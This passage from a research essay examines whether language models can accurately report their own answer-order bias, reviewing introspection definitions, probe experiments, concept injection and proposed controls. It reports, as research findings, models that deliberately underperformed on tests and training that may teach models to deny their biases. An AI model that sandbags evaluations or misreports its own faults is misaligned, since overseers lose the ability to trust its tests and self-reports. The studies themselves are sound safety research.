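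Changing the prompt to suit each checkpoint creates another problem, because the prompt affects the measured bias. Li and colleagues found that the gap between DeepSeek-V3.2's best and worst answer positions was 1.6 points without worked examples and 10.1 points with five. If a tester gave the base model examples and the chat model none, the resulting difference in bias could be mistaken for an effect of training. The prompt and the way of answering should therefore be the same at every checkpoint. Starting from a model that already follows instructions avoids most of these difficulties.

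### Training that changes how a model describes itself

A model's reported order bias may change in the right direction for reasons unrelated to option order. Fine-tuning on unusual choices might make the model more willing to admit faults of every kind, and later training might undo this. Its reported order bias would then rise and fall with its actual bias by coincidence.

To detect this, the tester can ask about a control property at each checkpoint. The control should be another fault, because readiness to admit faults wouldn't affect how the model reports a neutral property such as answer length. Suppose the control is the share of arithmetic problems that model Y gets wrong, and the training doesn't change this share.

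| | Before training | Preference trained in | Preference trained out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated flip rate | 5% | 9% | 4% |
| Measured arithmetic errors | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Stated arithmetic errors, first case | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Stated arithmetic errors, second case | 6% | 11% | 5% |

If only the model's report about order changes, that suggests the change is specific to order. If the model also reports more arithmetic errors without making more, the training has probably changed how it talks about its faults in general, and its stated flip rates are no longer good evidence that it can report its order bias. The tester can also run the reverse test by training another copy to make arithmetic mistakes. That copy's stated error rate should rise, and its stated flip rate should change only if its measured flip rate does.

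Such controls are especially important when a model has been trained to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes fine-tuned versions of a model describe the behavior they have learned. When they tried it on two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the responses mentioned such behavior, compared with 15.8% for similar models that didn't underperform. The rate was higher for the underperforming models, but nearly half of the 33.0% might have appeared even if they hadn't underperformed.

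The same experiments give a reason for caution about deliberately trained biases. The model described a behavior in 22% to 26% of responses when Shenoy and colleagues had trained it into the model after building the add-on, but in only 8% to 10% when the behavior had been there all along. They tested only two behaviors, and neither involved option order. But if the pattern holds more widely, a model might correctly report a newly learned first-option preference but fail to report the order bias it already had.

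## What a gap or a match shows about introspection

Suppose a model reports that reordering the options changes its answer on 12% of a certain kind of question, and an audit using four orders gives the same figure. The report is accurate, but researchers disagree about what else it needs to count as introspection. Much of the disagreement is about how the model arrived at the number. This also matters to anyone who wants to rely on the report, because if the model repeated a published average, the report will become inaccurate once further training changes the bias.

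### Three definitions and one accurate report

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a deliberately undemanding definition. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism that helped cause the report. They don't count Google's Gemini as introspecting when it described writing a poem about elephants and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. It couldn't have done so, and was probably imitating human writers. They do count a case in which Gemini judged whether its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, was high or low. Gemini based its judgment on text it had written, which the temperature had affected. By this definition, the 12% report is introspective if whatever makes the model's answers depend on order also affected the number.

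Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this is too lenient. If someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake, the person can correctly say they have a fever, and the fever caused the report, but anyone else could have read the thermometer too. Hunger is different because, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out, people know they are hungry without observing their own behavior.

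Song and colleagues therefore count a self-report as introspection only if it comes from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same or less computation. Judging a model's sampling temperature from its text fails this test. Four OpenAI and Google models nearly always answered "high" after being asked to write a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged the temperature no more accurately from their own sentences than from other models' sentences.

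An outsider can also measure option-order bias, but it takes many runs. Estimating a 12% flip rate with a standard error of 2 points takes about 0.12 × 0.88 / 0.02² = 264 questions, or more than 1,000 runs if each question is asked in four orders. A model that reliably gave the right figure in one short reply would meet this definition, provided nobody could guess it equally well from public information.

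Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, sets four criteria:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: the description would change if the internal state changed.
- Internality: the state affects the description directly, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model has internally registered a fact about its own state, and isn't just voicing an impulse.

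To explain the last criterion, Lindsey imagines stimulating a model so that it tends to say "love". If the model is then asked what it is thinking about, it may truthfully answer "love" without having recognized anything about itself. A model strongly biased toward the first option could likewise answer "first" when asked, "Do you favor the first option or the last?" Lindsey prefers to call predictions such as "I would change my answer on 12 questions in 100" self-modeling or self-simulation, and reserves "introspection" for access to internal states.

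The table applies the three definitions to four ways in which the model could have arrived at 12%.

| How the model arrived at 12% | Comșa and Shanahan | Song and colleagues | Lindsey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated a published average for similar models | No | No | No, because its own bias played no part |
| Answered sample questions in several orders in writing and counted the changes | Yes | No, because an outsider can do the same | No, because it relied on its own output |
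| Worked out those answers internally | Yes | Only if this beats an equally cheap outside test | Self-simulation |
| Registered its preference for certain positions | Yes | Only if this beats an equally cheap outside test | Yes, for the preference itself |

### What could produce a gap

If the model had answered 2% instead of 12%, its report would have met none of the three definitions, since each requires accuracy. But the error could have several causes, which need different remedies.

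| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The model has no internal information about its bias | Neither a probe nor training in self-report recovers the information |
| The information doesn't reach the report | A probe recovers it while the model's reports stay wrong |
| Training has taught the model to deny bias | The model gives a much higher figure for a typical model, or for itself once that training is removed |
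| The model misread the question | It also misreads a written record of another model's flips, and rewording corrects both answers |
| The measurements are noisy | The gap shrinks or changes direction when the tester uses more questions |

A probe (here, a simple classifier trained on internal activity) can only learn to predict something that varies. A model's overall flip rate doesn't vary from one run to the next, so the probe would have to predict which questions flip or distinguish copies of the model that have different biases.

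Probes have repeatedly found information that models failed to report. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers scored about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet a probe detected the alteration with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where chance is 50%. A model trained to report such changes classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs correctly, so the question and the scoring don't explain the other models' failure.

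Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the eight models, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but it was less confident in that answer when its activity had been altered (a score of 0.647). A tester who only asks a model whether option order affects it could miss a similar signal, so it's worth recording the model's confidence too.

The size of such a gap can depend heavily on the test. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's processing of one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in training, a probe identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). The finished base model answered correctly 89.6% of the time when they altered its processing at layer 0, but only 37.7% at layer 6.

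A successful probe also doesn't show that the model could use the information. Even when the network was untrained and its weights were random, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time. Rubin and colleagues note that a model's answer doesn't have to depend on the features the probe reads. Accurate reports after training in self-report are stronger evidence that the information can influence what a model reports, although the training may have created that influence.

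In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in three open models. One group of heads affected whether the model reported a change at all, and another affected which location it named. When they reset the first group to its normal activity, the model could answer that nothing had changed even though the second group still carried the location. Similarly, a model that denies being affected by option order could have usable information about its bias that doesn't reach its report, though nobody seems to have tested this.

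Some evidence also suggests that training can make models reluctant to introspect. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were unwilling to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained to avoid refusals did better. But some of those versions also reported internal changes that hadn't happened. So if a model reports more bias once the training behind this reluctance is removed, the tester still has to check whether the new figure is more accurate or the model has just become more willing to admit to bias.

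Even when a model reads the question correctly, its report and its choices may depend on different patterns of internal activity. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four open models by adding the same pattern to a model's activity while it filled in questionnaires and while it played risk-taking games. Patterns built from descriptions of personality clearly shifted questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and test, but shifted behavior in none of 40. Patterns built from the model's own choices shifted behavior in all 16 combinations and had only weak effects on self-report.

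A tester could do the same for option order by building one pattern from runs where the model chose the first option and runs where it chose the last. If adding this pattern changed the model's choices but not its stated bias, rewording the question probably wouldn't close the gap.

### What could produce a match

A model may report its own option-order bias accurately because it has learned from published work how language models behave. This is the simplest alternative explanation to introspection, and researchers can rule it out by comparing copies of one model trained to have different biases.

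Self-simulation is harder to exclude. A model that sees a few sample questions could answer each of them in several orders, count the changes and report the result. Doing this in writing may be useful, but it takes about as much computation as if the tester ran the same test. Requiring the model to answer immediately with a number prevents written simulation, but may not prevent simulation inside the model. For example, the models that Binder and colleagues trained could name the second character of an answer without writing the answer first.

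The accuracy of a model's report is a clue to how the model produced it. A model that simulates five questions can only get an estimate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If the true flip rate is 12%, the estimate will be 0% about half the time, with a standard error of 14.5 points. A model whose reports are reliably within 2 or 3 points of the true rate must be using something else, or simulating far more questions than it was shown.

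A more direct test uses two equally difficult sets of sample questions, one on which the model flips and one on which it doesn't. The tester shows the model one set at a time and each time asks for its flip rate on the same larger collection of questions. If the model gives a much higher figure after seeing the first set, it is probably simulating its answers to the samples. If it is reporting a standing tendency, the two figures should be about the same.

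In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation can give a model information that an outsider reading the same prompt lacks. They still don't count self-simulation as introspection in the strong sense, because the model only reads off the result of an ordinary computation. Strong introspection would require an internal state that represents something about that computation, such as "I reached this answer by guessing".

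Training could also cause both a bias and the report that matches it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one model to make risky choices and another to write insecure code. When they asked the models about themselves, 100% of the first model's responses and 85% of the second's showed awareness of the trained behavior. They then found a single pattern of activity for each behavior that, when added to the original model, produced such responses at about the same rates (100% and 87%).

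Lindsey takes a related result as evidence that this kind of self-awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism. But one of the questions was "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and a model that had been pushed toward risk in general could answer "risk" even if its answer did not draw on any information about its choices. The same training would then have caused both the choices and the answer, without the answer depending on the choices.

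To test for a common cause, a tester could cancel a model's position preference internally, for example by adding an activation pattern that evens out its choices, and then ask about the bias again. The reported bias should fall if the report depends on the preference, and stay the same if the two only came from the same training. The report might draw on the preference at an earlier layer than the one where the tester cancels it, so the test should cover several layers.

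Reports can also depend on a signal that is merely correlated with the one they describe. Rubin and colleagues cite *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) as evidence that even accurate reports can depend on such a signal, and that training on direct interventions makes this less common. For option order, the obvious candidate for the correlated signal is general uncertainty.

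### Cues in the question itself

A model can sometimes work out the right report from its input. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which models read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The original researchers had computed a label for each sentence from the model's internal activity. After seeing some labeled examples, the model had to label new sentences, and its success seemed to show that it could access its own internal states.

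Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the models' input word representations, before any layer had processed them. The classifier did as well as the models or better. When the researchers replaced the labels with ones based on an arbitrary pattern of activity unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have achieved by always giving the most common label.

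A model that predicts which answers it will change when the options are reordered could be using cues in the question text, such as how close the options are or whether one of them is "all of the above". A classifier trained to predict these changes from the text alone can control for this. If the model's predictions are no better than the classifier's, they don't show that it used any internal information. This control can account for cues that a measure of question difficulty misses.

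Singh and colleagues also describe stronger evidence. Applied to option order, their criteria would require an internal signal that represents order effects across subjects and label formats. The model should also use this signal for other purposes, such as hedging when order has decided its answer. The signal should respond to order effects even when question difficulty stays the same.

### Can one run reveal a pattern over many?

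Some might argue that these tests are unnecessary because a model can't introspect on option-order bias at all.

1. Option-order bias is a pattern in how a model answers the same question in several orders.
2. A single run normally contains only one order.
3. Introspection gives access only to what is present in the current run.
4. Therefore, introspection can't reveal option-order bias.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the cause of the pattern may be present in every run. A kitchen scale that reads 200 grams too high produces a pattern of wrong readings, but the needle shows the error even when the pan is empty. Similarly, a model's preference for early positions is stored in its weights and could affect its internal activity even while it answers a question about itself.

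The argument would also rule out reports that models have given. Risk-seeking is a pattern across many choices, yet the model that Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned described its own risk-seeking in conversations that contained no gambles. The models that reported implanted decision weights also did so in conversations without any choices. These cases don't settle whether the models introspected, because, as Singh and colleagues note, training may have stored a fact about the implanted preferences that the models later retrieved. But they do show that a model can report a tendency without seeing instances of it in the conversation.

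Order bias may still be harder to report than the tendencies above, which researchers had deliberately trained into the model. People also often write about risk-seeking, so the model already had words for it. The mechanism that lets a model report a tendency may also be specific to that tendency. The patterns that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and adding the risk pattern led a model to describe its code as insecure in only 18% to 22% of responses.

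A flip rate raises a further difficulty because it depends on how often a set of questions has two closely matched options. A model can't determine this from its internal states alone if it hasn't seen the questions. Introspection could therefore more plausibly produce the report "I lean toward the first option" than "reordering changes 12% of my answers", unless the model also gets representative sample questions.

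### Why detecting an injected concept is different

The best-known positive evidence for introspection comes from Lindsey's experiments with concept injection. He recorded the internal activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a Claude model, added that pattern to the model's activity in another conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It reported the injection before writing the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models reported one.

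It isn't clear what the models detect. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal activity. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had shown results like Claude's in the original test, often reported these prompts as injections. Even when they could give a different answer for each, they couldn't reliably tell the prompts from the injections. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect that something has happened but can't reliably identify the concept.

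Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to anything unusual could explain the results. Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an unusual internal change is a form of introspective access, as long as the report is grounded, is internal, and does more than put the change into words.

Whichever side is right, success at this task is weak evidence that a model can report its option-order bias. An injected concept is a temporary departure from the model's normal activity, and Lindsey suggests that models may detect it with a mechanism for spotting anomalies. Option-order bias is part of that normal activity, so such a mechanism would have nothing to detect. Noticing a change is also easier than stating how large a tendency is.

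Lindsey doubts that his results reflect one general ability. Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when he injected them about two-thirds of the way through its layers, but its ability to recognize words that someone else had put into its reply depended most on a layer slightly past the middle. He thinks the simplest explanation is a set of narrow mechanisms, and he leaves open whether models can introspect on representations of their own behavioral tendencies.

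A model may also detect something internally but choose the wrong label when reporting it. In Zou and colleagues' experiments, Llama 3.1 8B named the altered position correctly in 71.6% of trials when the positions were labeled 0 to 9 in order, but in only 35.7% when the digits were shuffled. The labels therefore affected its reports about its internal activity, much as they can affect its answers to exam questions.
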